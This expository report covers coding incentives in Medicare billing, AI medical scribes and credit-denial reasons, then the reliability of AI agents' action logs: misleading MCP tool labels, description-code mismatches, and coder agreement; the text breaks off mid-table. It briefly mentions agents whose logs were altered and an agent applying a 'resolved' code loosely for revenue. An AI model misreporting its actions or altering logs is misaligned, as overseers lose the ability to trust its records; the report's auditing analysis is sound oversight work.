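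Upcoding means choosing a better-paid code than the chart supports. Leaving out a complication is also miscoding, but it costs the hospital money. Researchers use "coding intensity" for the number and severity of the codes recorded, whether or not they are accurate.

Through its Medicare Advantage programme, Medicare also pays private insurers to cover people who prefer a private plan. Insurers receive more for members with higher risk scores, which Medicare calculates largely from their recorded diagnoses.

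### When the price of a code changed

Until 1988, patients qualified for the higher-priced code in many DRG pairs if they had a complication or were over 69. Medicare then dropped the age criterion and recalculated the prices, which widened the price gap much more in some pairs than in others. Dafny (2005) used this reform in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* The reform produced large price changes for 43 per cent of Medicare admissions.

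Hospitals moved patients into higher-paying codes most where the price had risen most, and this response was especially strong at for-profit hospitals. Dafny estimated the extra payments at about $330 million to $425 million a year.

If patients had become sicker, complications should have risen across all the pairs, not mainly in those whose price gap had grown. Dafny also found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the better-paid diagnoses or treated them more intensively. Patients under 70 provide a clearer test than older ones, because before the reform age alone secured the higher price for older patients, and coders had no financial reason to record their complications. Some of the later increase among older patients could therefore be coders accurately recording complications they used to leave out.

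The reform also removed a criterion that is hard to dispute, the patient's age, and left one that requires judgement. This is a useful warning for anyone revising a list of codes, although the study can't separate the effect of removing the age criterion from the effect of the prices.

### The same population under two kinds of insurance

Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, compared private Medicare plans with ordinary Medicare, where diagnoses do not affect most payments to doctors and hospitals. They looked at how the average risk score of everyone in a local market changed as private plans gained members, because comparing the two groups' scores directly would be misleading if healthier people prefer private plans.

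Suppose the average risk score of a county's Medicare population would be 1.00 if ordinary Medicare covered everyone. If private plans record scores 10 per cent higher for similar people, the county's average rises to about 1.02 when they cover a fifth of the population and 1.04 when they cover two-fifths. If the plans record scores the same way as ordinary Medicare but attract healthier people, the average stays at 1.00 because it still includes everyone.

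Geruso and Layton found that members of private plans had risk scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than they would have had under ordinary Medicare. UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), which describes an earlier version of the study, reports that scores were highest at the most integrated insurers, such as those owned by physicians. Insurers need doctors to record the diagnoses, which is presumably easier to arrange when both belong to the same business.

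The method assumes that people's health did not worsen where and when private plans grew. It also measures a difference in coding, not an error rate. Doctors in ordinary Medicare have little financial reason to record every diagnosis, so part of the difference may be conditions they left out. A regulator could use a similar comparison to find firms that code differently, and would need case files only to find out which firm was right.

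### AI note-taking and the codes billed

An AI scribe listens to a patient's visit and drafts the doctor's note. Other AI tools read notes and test results and propose billing codes. The US Government Accountability Office's briefing *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21 per cent in 2024 to 28 per cent in 2026.

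Advisory Board (2026) lists three ways scribes can raise a doctor's income. Two of them change the coding: a fuller note may justify billing for a more complex visit, and the scribe may suggest codes the doctor would have left out. The third, which does not change the coding, is that the time saved may allow more visits.

The best-designed of the recent studies, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), found a small effect. It followed 1,565 physicians at one Californian health system, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe. It compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change among non-adopters over the same weeks, adjusting for factors such as visit length and the patient's other illnesses. Billing was measured in relative value units, Medicare's scale for pricing medical services.

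Doctors who adopted the scribe billed 0.04 more units per visit, which is about $1.30 at Medicare's 2025 rates. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week, and altogether billed 1.81 more units a week, or $3,044 a year. Some of that money came from the extra visits, but the study did not establish whether the rest came from more services, more accurate coding or upcoding. Doctors chose whether to use the scribe, so adopters may have differed in ways that the adjustments did not account for.

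Insurers did not refuse a larger share of the adopters' claims. This is only weak evidence that the codes were right, because an insurer can accept a claim without comparing it with the chart.

### Fuller records or inflated bills

Two analyses from spring 2026 reached opposite conclusions about larger increases. *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, from the health-data company Trilliant Health, studied six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established ones.

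Trilliant Health thinks doctors previously billed too little because their notes were incomplete or they feared prosecution for overbilling. One of its researchers, quoted in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, adds that scribes reliably record how long a visit lasted, which alone can determine the billing code. But the analysis had no comparison group, it mostly covered a period before scribes were common, and the rules for coding visits changed in 2021.

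Trilliant Health also argues that fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among unrelated health systems or their suppliers. That doesn't follow, because hospitals that face the same prices and buy similar software could all move towards higher-paying codes without coordinating, as the hospitals Dafny studied appear to have done long before AI scribes.

Blue Cross and Blue Shield, a group of insurers that pay these bills, offers the opposite reading. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the group's hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals where coding had grown most, the share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8 to 59.8 per cent. In the other hospitals, it rose from 51.2 to 55.4 per cent. The analysts chose the first set of hospitals for their growth, which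 accounts for some of the difference.

Their stronger evidence is about anaemia caused by bleeding after childbirth. The table shows the percentage of maternity stays with each code.

| Hospitals | Anaemia, spring 2022 | Anaemia, early 2025 | Transfusions, spring 2022 | Transfusions, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia coding grew by more than 30 per cent | 4.0 | 12.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Other hospitals | 7.9 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

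Wennberg and colleagues infer that the patients had not become much sicker, because transfusions hardly rose. However, the first group started well below the others, so a rise from 4 to 8 per cent could be a correction of earlier gaps. Only the rise beyond 8 per cent is hard to explain this way.

RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a rebuttal written for billing specialists, objects to using transfusions as the test for whether anaemia can be coded. The official coding rules also allow a secondary diagnosis if staff evaluated or monitored the condition. A hospital that tested a woman's blood and kept her under observation could correctly code anaemia without giving her a transfusion.

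One insurer in the group also checked charts at a hospital system where coding of this anaemia had grown unusually fast, from 2.9 per cent of maternity stays in 2022 to 23.5 per cent in 2024. The insurer and its own obstetrician found that fewer than 20 per cent of the audited cases met established clinical criteria. This is much stronger evidence of miscoding than the transfusion rates, though the insurer had a stake in the result, did not give the number of charts, and chose an extreme case.

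The audit partly fits both readings. If the audited cases were typical of 2024, up to 4.7 per cent of maternity patients really had the condition, which is more than the 2.9 per cent coded in 2022. The hospital system may have recorded too few cases at first and then far too many.

Wennberg and colleagues inferred AI's role from the timing, surveys and suppliers' announcements, without measuring which hospitals used it. In one of those announcements, a supplier claimed that its scribe earns hospitals an extra $13,000 per clinician a year, more than four times the figure Holmgren and colleagues measured. A policy brief, *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race*, notes that suppliers who once sold scribes as a cure for burnout now advertise the extra revenue.

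The insurers' follow-up analysis in September 2026 put the cost of rising coding intensity at $942 million from 2023 to 2025, according to Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI*. Hospitals where coding intensity grew fastest coded more bowel operations as complex, although intensive care, transfusions, repeat operations and lengths of stay were similar or lower. Makers of billing tools blamed the billing system, not AI, in LaPointe's (2026) *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*.

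Hospitals reply that their patients are older and sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) cites a rise of about 5 per cent in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals' own DRG codes determine that index, so it would rise whether patients became sicker or coders coded more aggressively. The association argues more convincingly that simpler care has moved out of hospitals, leaving the harder cases behind, and that revised guidelines have encouraged more specific diagnoses.

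The association also points out that some insurers describe their members as sick when diagnoses raise the insurers' income, and as healthier when hospitals bill the insurers. The same firm can therefore want more severe codes in one part of its business and milder ones in another.

Few people seem to dispute the increase. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and health-care providers agreed in private that scribes were raising coding intensity. The chart audit shows that serious inflation can happen, but nobody has published a large independent audit that compares AI-assisted codes with what happened in the room. The evidence supports a modest effect of scribes on visit codes, but it does not establish how much of the larger hospital increase is due to AI or how much of it is false.

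### Turning a credit score into a reason

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require American lenders who refuse someone credit to tell the applicant the main reasons, or that they can ask for the reasons. The rule's sample form lists about two dozen reasons, such as "Length of employment", and has an "other" line for the lender to fill in.

A scoring model produces a number, so the lender has to derive the reasons for a refusal. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with those of a reference group, ranks the shortfalls and translates the largest into reason codes. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts at least two reference groups: applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and all applicants.

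These can give different answers. Suppose a lender requires 70 points and refuses an applicant who has 55.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of paying on time | 25 | 28 | 3 | 40 | 15 |
| Size of card balances | 20 | 29 | 9 | 30 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 14 | 4 | 15 | 5 |
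| Total | 55 | 71 | 16 | 85 | 30 |

The applicant's main problem is large card balances if the lender compares the applicant with people who only just passed, but late payment if the comparison is with everyone. Both calculations are correct. A notice that lists several reasons would probably mention both problems, but a database that kept only the first reason would record the same refusal under different codes at two lenders using different comparisons.

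More complex models make the choice harder, because the effect of one factor may depend on another. A common method, Shapley values, averages the change in the score from adding each factor, across every possible order of adding them. In a simple points system like this one, Shapley values reproduce the shortfalls in the table, so the lender still has to choose a reference group. An auditor comparing lenders would need to know which method and which group each used.

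### The bureau's two circulars

In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, said that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit even if their model is too complex for them to identify those reasons easily, and that not understanding the model is no defense. The CFPB also warned that methods for explaining a model afterwards only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation.

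A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the sample form. A lender may not tick the closest reason on the form if it does not accurately describe why credit was refused. For example, if an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, ticking "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law. The lender would have to give the profession as the reason, even though the form does not list it. A lender might well prefer the vaguer reason because it sounds ordinary and is less likely to provoke a challenge.

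The circulars explained existing law and could not add to it. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and it is uncertain whether either circular still represents the bureau's policy in 2026. The underlying duties still apply because they come from the Act and Regulation B. Regulation B requires lenders to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit, and under its commentary those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Applicants can also sue without the bureau's help.

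### Which safeguards worked

Checking a sample of codes against source documents is a good way to find errors. The maternity audit found them, and the agency that runs Medicare reported in May 2025 that its audits of private plans for 2011 to 2013 had found overpayments of 5 to 8 per cent. Such audits may not have deterred much, perhaps because the results came more than a decade later. The size of the repayment matters too, since an insurer that has to repay only the errors found in 200 sampled charts can keep the overpayments from all its other charts.

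AI scribes weaken this safeguard because the same tool may write the note and suggest the code. An auditor comparing the two would then be checking one output of the software against another. A recording of the visit would be a better source, but GAO warns that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts. It also warns that few independent studies have tested the tools' accuracy.

Penalties are large but have not ended upcoding. National Law Review's *AI in Medical Documentation and Coding* stresses that health-care providers remain responsible for a claim however they generated the code. Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations of fraudulent coding, and the insurer Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million in March 2026. The American Hospital Association cites an official estimate from 2025 that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare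 plans. These figures can't show how much upcoding there would have been without penalties. If Trilliant Health is right that fear of prosecution made doctors bill too little, penalties can also cause undercoding.

Some insurers use software to lower a hospital's codes without reading the chart. The association says insurers often reverse these decisions on appeal. A check by the opposing party can correct inflated codes, but that party also has a stake, and if it doesn't read the chart, its judgement is unsupported too.

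Tighter definitions have a mixed record. The 2021 rules for visits based the code on the total time or the complexity of the doctor's decisions, and put less weight on how much history and examination the note contained. Time is easier to verify than complexity, but doctors can use either. The share of high-level codes continued to rise at the six health systems Trilliant Health studied.

Another approach is to reduce the reward for a doubtful code. Geruso recommended giving less weight in the payment formula to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate. Medicare moved in this direction with a formula phased in from 2024 to 2026, which gives most diabetes codes the same weight whether or not the patient has complications. Medicare also cuts all private plans' risk scores by a flat 5.9 per cent, which saves money but penalises careful coders as much as aggressive ones.

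In lending, each applicant can claim up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and an auditor could rerun the model to test a stated reason. There seems to be no published measurement of how often lenders' stated reasons match the actual ones, so nobody can say how well these safeguards work.

### What firms would gain by miscoding their agents' actions

Most firms are not paid according to the codes in their agents' logs, so they have less reason than hospitals to inflate them. The closest parallel is a supplier that charges a shop for each customer-service case the supplier's AI agent resolves. If the agent also logs the "case resolved" code, the supplier earns more when the code is applied loosely, for example to abandoned chats. The shop could check a sample of resolved cases against the conversations and count how many of those customers came back.

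When a regulator counts or penalises a code, the coder has the opposite incentive, to make the action look milder. Cruise had this incentive to leave the dragging out of its crash report. If a consumer authority published each shop's rate of refused refunds, a shop might start coding refusals as "customer did not complete claim". Dafny's results suggest that the incentive would be strongest where two codes are easy to confuse but have very different consequences.

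The shop's refusal rate could become misleading without anyone lying. An engineer might adjust the coding software whenever a manager complained about an unfair "refusal" code, but never hear about refusals the software had coded too mildly. After a year of these corrections, the recorded refusal rate would be lower, even though the agent treated customers exactly as before.

An authority could look for this by comparing the codes with something the shop has less control over, as Wennberg and colleagues did with transfusions. If coded refusals fell by half but the bank's records showed no rise in refunds per claim, the authority would have good reason to read a random sample of the conversations. It would also need conversations from before the fall, because the shop might have stopped coding abandoned claims as refusals.

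## Measurements of how far tool labels match what tools do

A shop that logs its agent's actions automatically needs software to choose a code for each tool call. The easiest way is to base the code on the name, description or risk labels that the tool's publisher has already written. Most publishers have nothing to gain from a shop's refund figures, so they largely lack the incentives that distort medical billing. But they write this text to help agents choose tools, nobody has to check it against the software, and one mistake would miscode every call to that tool.

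### The four MCP labels

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. Since March 2025, publishers have been able to attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool. The July 2026 schema from the Model Context Protocol project, which maintains the standard, defines them as follows.

| Label | Meaning if "yes" | Assumed if the publisher leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | No |
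| Destructive | The tool may make destructive changes ("no" means that it only adds things) | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | No |
| Open-world | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | Yes |

The destructive and idempotent labels apply only to tools that are not read-only. All four labels are optional, and the schema describes them as hints that are "not guaranteed to provide a faithful description of tool behavior". The protocol does not enforce them. A publisher can label a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files, as Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged in a blog post.

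The labels mainly help the agent's software decide whether to ask the user before calling a tool. An overcautious label makes the user approve a call unnecessarily, so it makes sense for the defaults to assume a tool is risky. In an audit log, the same label would falsely record a destructive action.

The labels also describe refunds poorly. A refund tool is not read-only, because it changes the payment system. But a refund adds a transaction and deletes nothing, so a publisher could honestly label the tool non-destructive even if the shop can never get the money back. Each label also applies to the whole tool, so the department store's "process_adjustment" would have the same four labels whatever the agent used it for.

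### The census of 98,291 tools

Trofimov and Novikov, whose effect-history model separates attempts from effects, also counted the labels on public tools. In July 2026 they asked all 9,234 remote servers in the official MCP registry for their lists of tools. A remote server runs on the publisher's side, and agents reach it over the internet. Of these servers, 4,838 listed at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

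One publisher, pipeworx-io, accounted for 45 per cent of the tools and had set all four labels on every one. Trofimov and Novikov therefore gave most figures with and without its tools.

| Share of tools, in per cent | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one label | 74.0 | 52.8 |
| All four labels | 61.7 | 30.3 |
| No labels | 26.0 | 47.2 |
| A destructive label that applies, whether "yes" or "no" | 12.9 | 11.7 |
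| Declared destructive | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Publishers had given the destructive label a value, true or false, on 65.8 per cent of all tools. They had also declared most of these tools read-only, which makes the destructive label meaningless. The label was informative for only 12.9 per cent of tools, and publishers had declared 3.1 per cent, or about 3,000, destructive.

How a logger treats missing labels would matter far more than these 3,000 declarations. A logger that coded a tool as destructive only when the publisher had said so would use that code for 3.1 per cent of tools. One that followed the protocol's defaults would also use it for every tool without labels, raising the share to at least 29 per cent, or 50 per cent without the largest publisher. Two firms with identical tools could therefore report very different numbers of destructive actions. A log should keep "not stated" as a separate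 value, as Trofimov and Novikov did in their data.

The census measures what publishers declared, without calling any of the tools, so its figures would be the same even if every declaration were false. It leaves out servers that users install on their own machines and 4,318 remote servers that failed to connect.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) covers part of that gap with a random sample of 400 locally installed servers. Only 195 started, and 58.8 per cent of their 2,766 tools had no labels. Each server labelled either all of its tools or none. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes another set of 1,856 tools, of which only 325 had any labels. Across these samples, the share of labelled tools ranges from under a fifth to about three-quarters, so a logger can't rely on labels alone in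 any of them.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

Nearly all tools have a name, and most have a description, so a logger could use these instead. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with the code behind them. They count a tool as inconsistent in either of two situations:

- what the description says the tool does differs from what the code does;
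- running the tool has effects that the description does not disclose.

If a tool's description mentions an effect that its code never produces, that effect does not meet the second condition, though it may meet the first if it was part of the tool's purpose.

Their example is a tool described as a weather query. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent whether a storm will delay her dishwasher, and the agent calls this tool with her town's name. The tool returns the forecast, but it also stores the town in a usage history, updates her user profile and reports the query as an analytics event. A logger that relied on the description would record only a "read". If an auditor later searched for "write" and "share" to find out where the agent had stored or sent customers' locations, the search would find nothing.

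Shi and colleagues distinguish seven types of mismatch and illustrate each with a tool that searches for files. The last column shows what would happen to a "read" code based on the tool's description.

| Type | Example | Effect on a "read" code |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | The tool also searches cloud storage | Leaves out a second search |
| Overclaimed function | The description promises a cloud search that the tool does not perform | Still correct |
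| Misclaimed function | The tool deletes the file | Wrong |
| Ambiguous function | The description is only "process local files" | A guess |
| Excessive use of resources | The tool first indexes the whole disk | Hides the extra work |
| Changed state | The tool changes who may open the folder | Leaves out a write |
| Leaked data | The tool uploads the search terms | Leaves out a share |

### How the detector works, and how well

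The researchers' detector, DCIChecker, first collects the tool's description and the code that runs when an agent calls it, including helper functions up to three levels deep. It then asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and the code are consistent and, in a separate query, whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers conflict, it queries the model a third time to weigh the reasons given for each.

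On 400 real tools that two of the researchers had checked by hand, the model found 47 per cent of the mismatches when asked only about consistency. When asked only about inconsistency, it found all of them, but 21 per cent of the tools it flagged had no mismatch. The full method found 97.46 per cent of the mismatches (its recall), and 96.00 per cent of the tools it flagged had one (its precision).

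Shi and colleagues then applied the detector to 19,200 tools from 2,214 public Python servers. It flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93 per cent of the total and 11.2 per cent of the 17,030 tools with a usable description.

The recall figure is too high for this larger set. The detector had flagged half of the 400 test tools, but in the larger set unflagged tools outnumbered flagged ones by about eight to one. Five of the 200 unflagged test tools had mismatches. If the same 2.5 per cent applies to all 15,123 unflagged tools with descriptions, the detector missed about 380 mismatches. Its recall would then be about 83 per cent, and about 13 per cent of described tools would have a mismatch. These estimates are rough because they depend on only five cases.

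### How many mismatches would produce a wrong code

Many of these mismatches would not make an action code wrong. Overclaiming was the most common type, at 35.4 per cent of cases, but a search tool that searches less than its publisher promised would still be coded correctly as a search tool. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8 per cent of cases, or about 470 tools, which is 2.8 per cent of those with descriptions. In these cases, the log would usually omit something the tool did. Some of the undeclared and misclaimed functions would also cause omissions, so the share of tools with a seriously misleading description is probably between 3 and 13 per cent.

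Some real mismatches would badly mislead an auditor. One publisher said its tool for placing orders on a financial exchange required the user's explicit approval, but the code submitted the order without asking. A logger that filled in the approval field from that description would record an approval nobody gave. Another tool, described as converting PDF files locally, uploaded them to an outside service.

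Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, had earlier found substantial mismatches in about 13 per cent of 10,240 servers. They compared the functions in each server's code with its documentation as a whole, and ignored documented features missing from the code. Their method probably missed many mismatches, because a version rebuilt by Shi and colleagues detected only 90 of 197 confirmed ones.

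Li and colleagues counted substantial mismatches in 11 per cent of the MCP servers at one marketplace (a website where people find these servers), 14 per cent at another and 22 per cent at a third. Two organisations that get their tools from different marketplaces could therefore have logs with very different error rates.

All these figures cover only public tools, and they give an unused tool the same weight as one that agents call a million times. Nobody has published a similar measurement for private tools, such as the refund tool that a large shop would probably write for itself.

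### Which tools are destructive

In *When Neither Side Confirms* (November 2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues studied destructive tools using the code of 1,000 repositories in the MCP registry. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. MCP's definition is narrower because it excludes tools that only add things. For example, a refund tool is destructive by the study's definition but arguably not by MCP's.

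Two language models from different companies independently classified 366 tools, with a written guide and access to the tools' code. They agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.70 (kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect). A third model settled the disagreements.

Two people then classified 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They were sure about 56 and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In the other five cases, the models had classed as destructive an action that the people judged reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Yao and colleagues estimate that correcting for this would remove about 12 per cent of the tools classed as destructive. Even classifying tools by reading their code would therefore somewhat overcount destructive ones.

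Simple rules did far worse. The researchers had found candidates for coding with an extractor that flagged a tool if its name contained a verb such as "delete", "send" or "transfer", if it had a destructive label, if the action was described as permanent, or if its code included a confirmation prompt. An automatic logger would probably use similar clues. To see what the extractor missed, the coders listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and found 319 destructive ones. The extractor had missed 265 of them, or 83 per cent.

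The extractor did not recognise about half of the missed tools (131) as tools, often because the programmers had registered them in unusual ways. A logger would avoid this problem because it records each tool when the agent calls it. But the extractor also failed to flag 134 (71 per cent) of the 188 destructive tools it did recognise. Such rules would probably also miss the department store's "process_adjustment", since neither word suggests that money leaves the account.

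The study also shows that the destructive label helps little. An estimated 70 per cent of destructive tools had neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step of their own, although the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 43 to 88 per cent. At least 10.6 per cent were labelled read-only or non-destructive. Some of those labels may be correct by MCP's definition, for example on a tool that sends emails, so 10.6 per cent is not an error rate. However, an auditor who searched the log for actions labelled destructive would still miss the actions of these tools.

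### What wrong codes do to a comparison

Suppose an auditor wants to compare how often two shops' agents delete customers' files. All the numbers here are invented. Each agent takes 100,000 actions a month, and each deletion action removes one file. The department store's agent deletes 1,000 files and the electronics chain's agent deletes 2,000, so the electronics chain's true deletion rate is twice the department store's.

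| Errors in the codes | Store's count | Chain's count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| Both logs miss 10 per cent of deletions | 900 | 1,800 | 2.0 |
| The store's log misses 10 per cent, the chain's 55 per cent | 900 | 900 | 1.0 |
| Both miss 10 per cent, and both code 1 per cent of other actions as deletions | 1,890 | 2,780 | 1.5 |

Missed deletions don't change the ratio if both logs miss the same share. If the shares differ, the comparison can be badly wrong, and the auditor can't tell from the counts. False deletions distort the ratio even when both firms have the same error rate. Because deletions are rare, mislabelling 1 per cent of the store's 99,000 other actions as deletions adds 990 false ones, nearly as many as the real ones.

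An auditor who knew the error rates could correct the counts. If *m* is the share of deletions that the log misses, *f* the share of other actions it wrongly codes as deletions, and *N* the total number of actions, then:

true deletions = (recorded deletions − *N* × *f*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *f*)

For the store in the last row, this gives (1,890 − 1,000) ÷ 0.89 = 1,000. But the result is very sensitive to *f*. If the auditor estimated *f* at 0.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the corrected figure would be about 1,220. To estimate a rate of 1 per cent to within 0.2 percentage points, the auditor would have to check roughly 9,500 randomly chosen actions at each firm.

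Errors from tool labels are unlikely to spread evenly over the log. If the chain's agent makes 800 of its 2,000 deletions through one tool whose publisher described it as an archive search, the log will miss all 800, and collecting more months of data would not correct the error. Mismatches also cluster by server. Shi and colleagues found that 8 per cent of servers accounted for 60 per cent of the mismatched tools. A general error rate for public tools is therefore a poor guide to the error rate at any particular firm.

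This clustering also makes the errors easier to fix. An agent with fifty tools may make millions of calls, but an auditor only has to check the tools to find a wrong label. If each record includes the tool's name and version, the firm can also correct the code for a mislabeled tool's past calls.

### Checking labels at publication

Shi and colleagues recommend that registries check each tool's description against its code before listing it, show users the result and reject clear mismatches. This seems to require little computation, since their detector makes two model queries for each tool and needed a third for 38 per cent of the real tools in the test. About 4 per cent of its alarms would be false, so publishers would need a way to appeal.

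A bigger difficulty is that the registry needs access to the code, but by August 2026, according to Afsar, half of the servers in the official registry were available only remotely. A publisher could give the registry one version of such a server and run another.

Tools also change after the check, so the registry would have to repeat it for every new version. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found that 3.3 per cent of description texts changed within 30 days. Descriptions therefore change fairly slowly, but the study did not observe the tools' behaviour, and a publisher can change what a tool does without changing its description.

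Better labels would help honest publishers. Five proposals for new MCP labels or related features were open in March 2026, including some for sensitive data. The maintainers distinguish a hint, which is still useful if some publishers get it wrong, from a contract, which is useful only if it is true, and argue that contracts belong in the software that controls or carries out the calls. An action code for audit is much closer to a contract. Firms that run both the agent and its tools can already add their own fields in MCP, such as a shared "refund" code, but other companies' software would ignore the field unless its developers had agreed to use it.

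### Deriving the code from observed effects

A logger could instead ignore the publisher's text and record what changed. It might compare a folder before and after each call, or read the database's own list of changes. This would catch the weather tool's local history. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, a similar independent record exposed altered logs of coding agents.

Tools can also be tested in advance. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports a small trial on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. A scanner that read the code missed all seven servers written in JavaScript, but running the servers in an isolated test environment exposed all nine.

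Ordinary servers are harder to run. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that plants recognisable values in files and settings and then looks for them in a tool's output. The scanner completed even a shallow scan for only 35 of 100 repositories. For safety, it skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest actions such as deleting, writing or deploying, which are often the ones an auditor cares about most. Because it relies on those names and descriptions, it might still run a deletion tool that its publisher had described as a search. Tan and colleagues caution that finding no leak does not prove that there was none.

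Watching effects during real use avoids artificial tests, but the shop can only watch systems it has access to. If a remote weather service stores the customer's town, the shop sees only the forecast. Some effects also appear after the call has ended, and the extra records may contain personal data that the shop then has to protect. Observation also doesn't show the reason for an action, such as whether a payment was goodwill.

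For most firms, the best approach is probably to have someone read the source code of each consequential tool, assign its action code by hand and repeat this when the tool changes, checking the action codes against the bank's or database's records. This is realistic for fifty tools, but it does not work for tools that can do almost anything, such as one in Shi and colleagues' study that runs any database command the agent sends. A call to that tool might look up a salary, change it or delete the whole table, so the logger has to determine the action code from the command.

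## Tests of whether different coders choose the same code

Choosing an action code for a database command takes judgement. If an agent blanks out a customer's old address, one firm might code the action as "update" and another as "delete". An auditor can compare the firms' logs only if their coders, whether people, fixed rules or AI models, usually give the same action the same code. Researchers test this by having several coders label the same material separately.

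### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two coders agree, but it is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two coders sort 100 actions into "consequential" and "routine".

| | Second coder: consequential | Second coder: routine |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: consequential | 5 | 5 |
| First coder: routine | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 actions, so raw agreement is 0.90. But each coder calls 10 actions consequential, and if they had picked those 10 at random, they would still have agreed often. The chance that both say "consequential" is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that both say "routine" is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes 0.82 in total. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

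kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for three or more coders. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a common threshold for strong agreement and 0.80 as the threshold in many texts.

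These thresholds are only a rough guide, because kappa depends on the mix of items. If each coder had called 50 actions consequential and they had still disagreed about 10, kappa would have been 0.80.

Kappa also doesn't show whether two firms' totals will match. In the example, both coders count 10 consequential actions, but only five actions are on both lists. That could be acceptable to an auditor who needs only totals, but not to one looking for a particular deletion. Totals differ most when one coder consistently favours a particular code.

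Both problems occur in practice. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a model that judged the user's side of 100 agent runs agreed with a person on 77 of them, but kappa was only 0.14 because the person had passed 90 of the runs. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a set of fixed rules for spotting problems in agents' runs matched a person's verdict on 24 of 27 runs, a respectable kappa of about 0.61, but caught only three of the six runs that had a problem.

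### How Act-ONOMY was built and tested

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents Act-ONOMY, a shared vocabulary for what agents do while they work. It has 10 actions, 46 subactions and 120 leaf categories. The actions are grounding (exchanging information with people, tools and other systems), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory. For example, "grounding" includes the subaction "interact with users", which includes the leaf "ask for clarification".

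The researchers took 35 papers about agents from major AI conferences and used a language model to extract 780 sentences describing an agent's behaviour. They reserved 116 sentences from seven papers for testing and dropped 99 from eight off-topic papers. For each of the remaining 565 sentences, a model proposed an existing or new code, and one of six authors accepted, renamed or rejected it. The list of codes started with six actions from an earlier theoretical framework and grew to 13, then shrank to 10 when the authors merged overlapping codes.

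Two authors then coded reserved sentences separately. After a warm-up batch, their kappa on 15 sentences was 0.53 for actions and 0.48 for subactions. They spent about 90 minutes discussing ambiguous definitions and wrote rules for borderline cases. On 20 new sentences, their kappa was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for subactions.

The gain is large for 90 minutes' work, but both samples are tiny. With 20 sentences, each coder could have used at most 20 of the 46 subactions. The two coders had also discussed the difficult cases, whereas a coder at another firm would have only the written rules.

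In an appendix, Gao and colleagues report further tests on records of real agent runs. The models were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table gives kappa at each level.

| Coders and material | Action | Subaction | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, 20 sentences from papers | 0.87 | 0.72 | – |
| A model and one of those people, sentences from papers | 0.74 | 0.71 | – |
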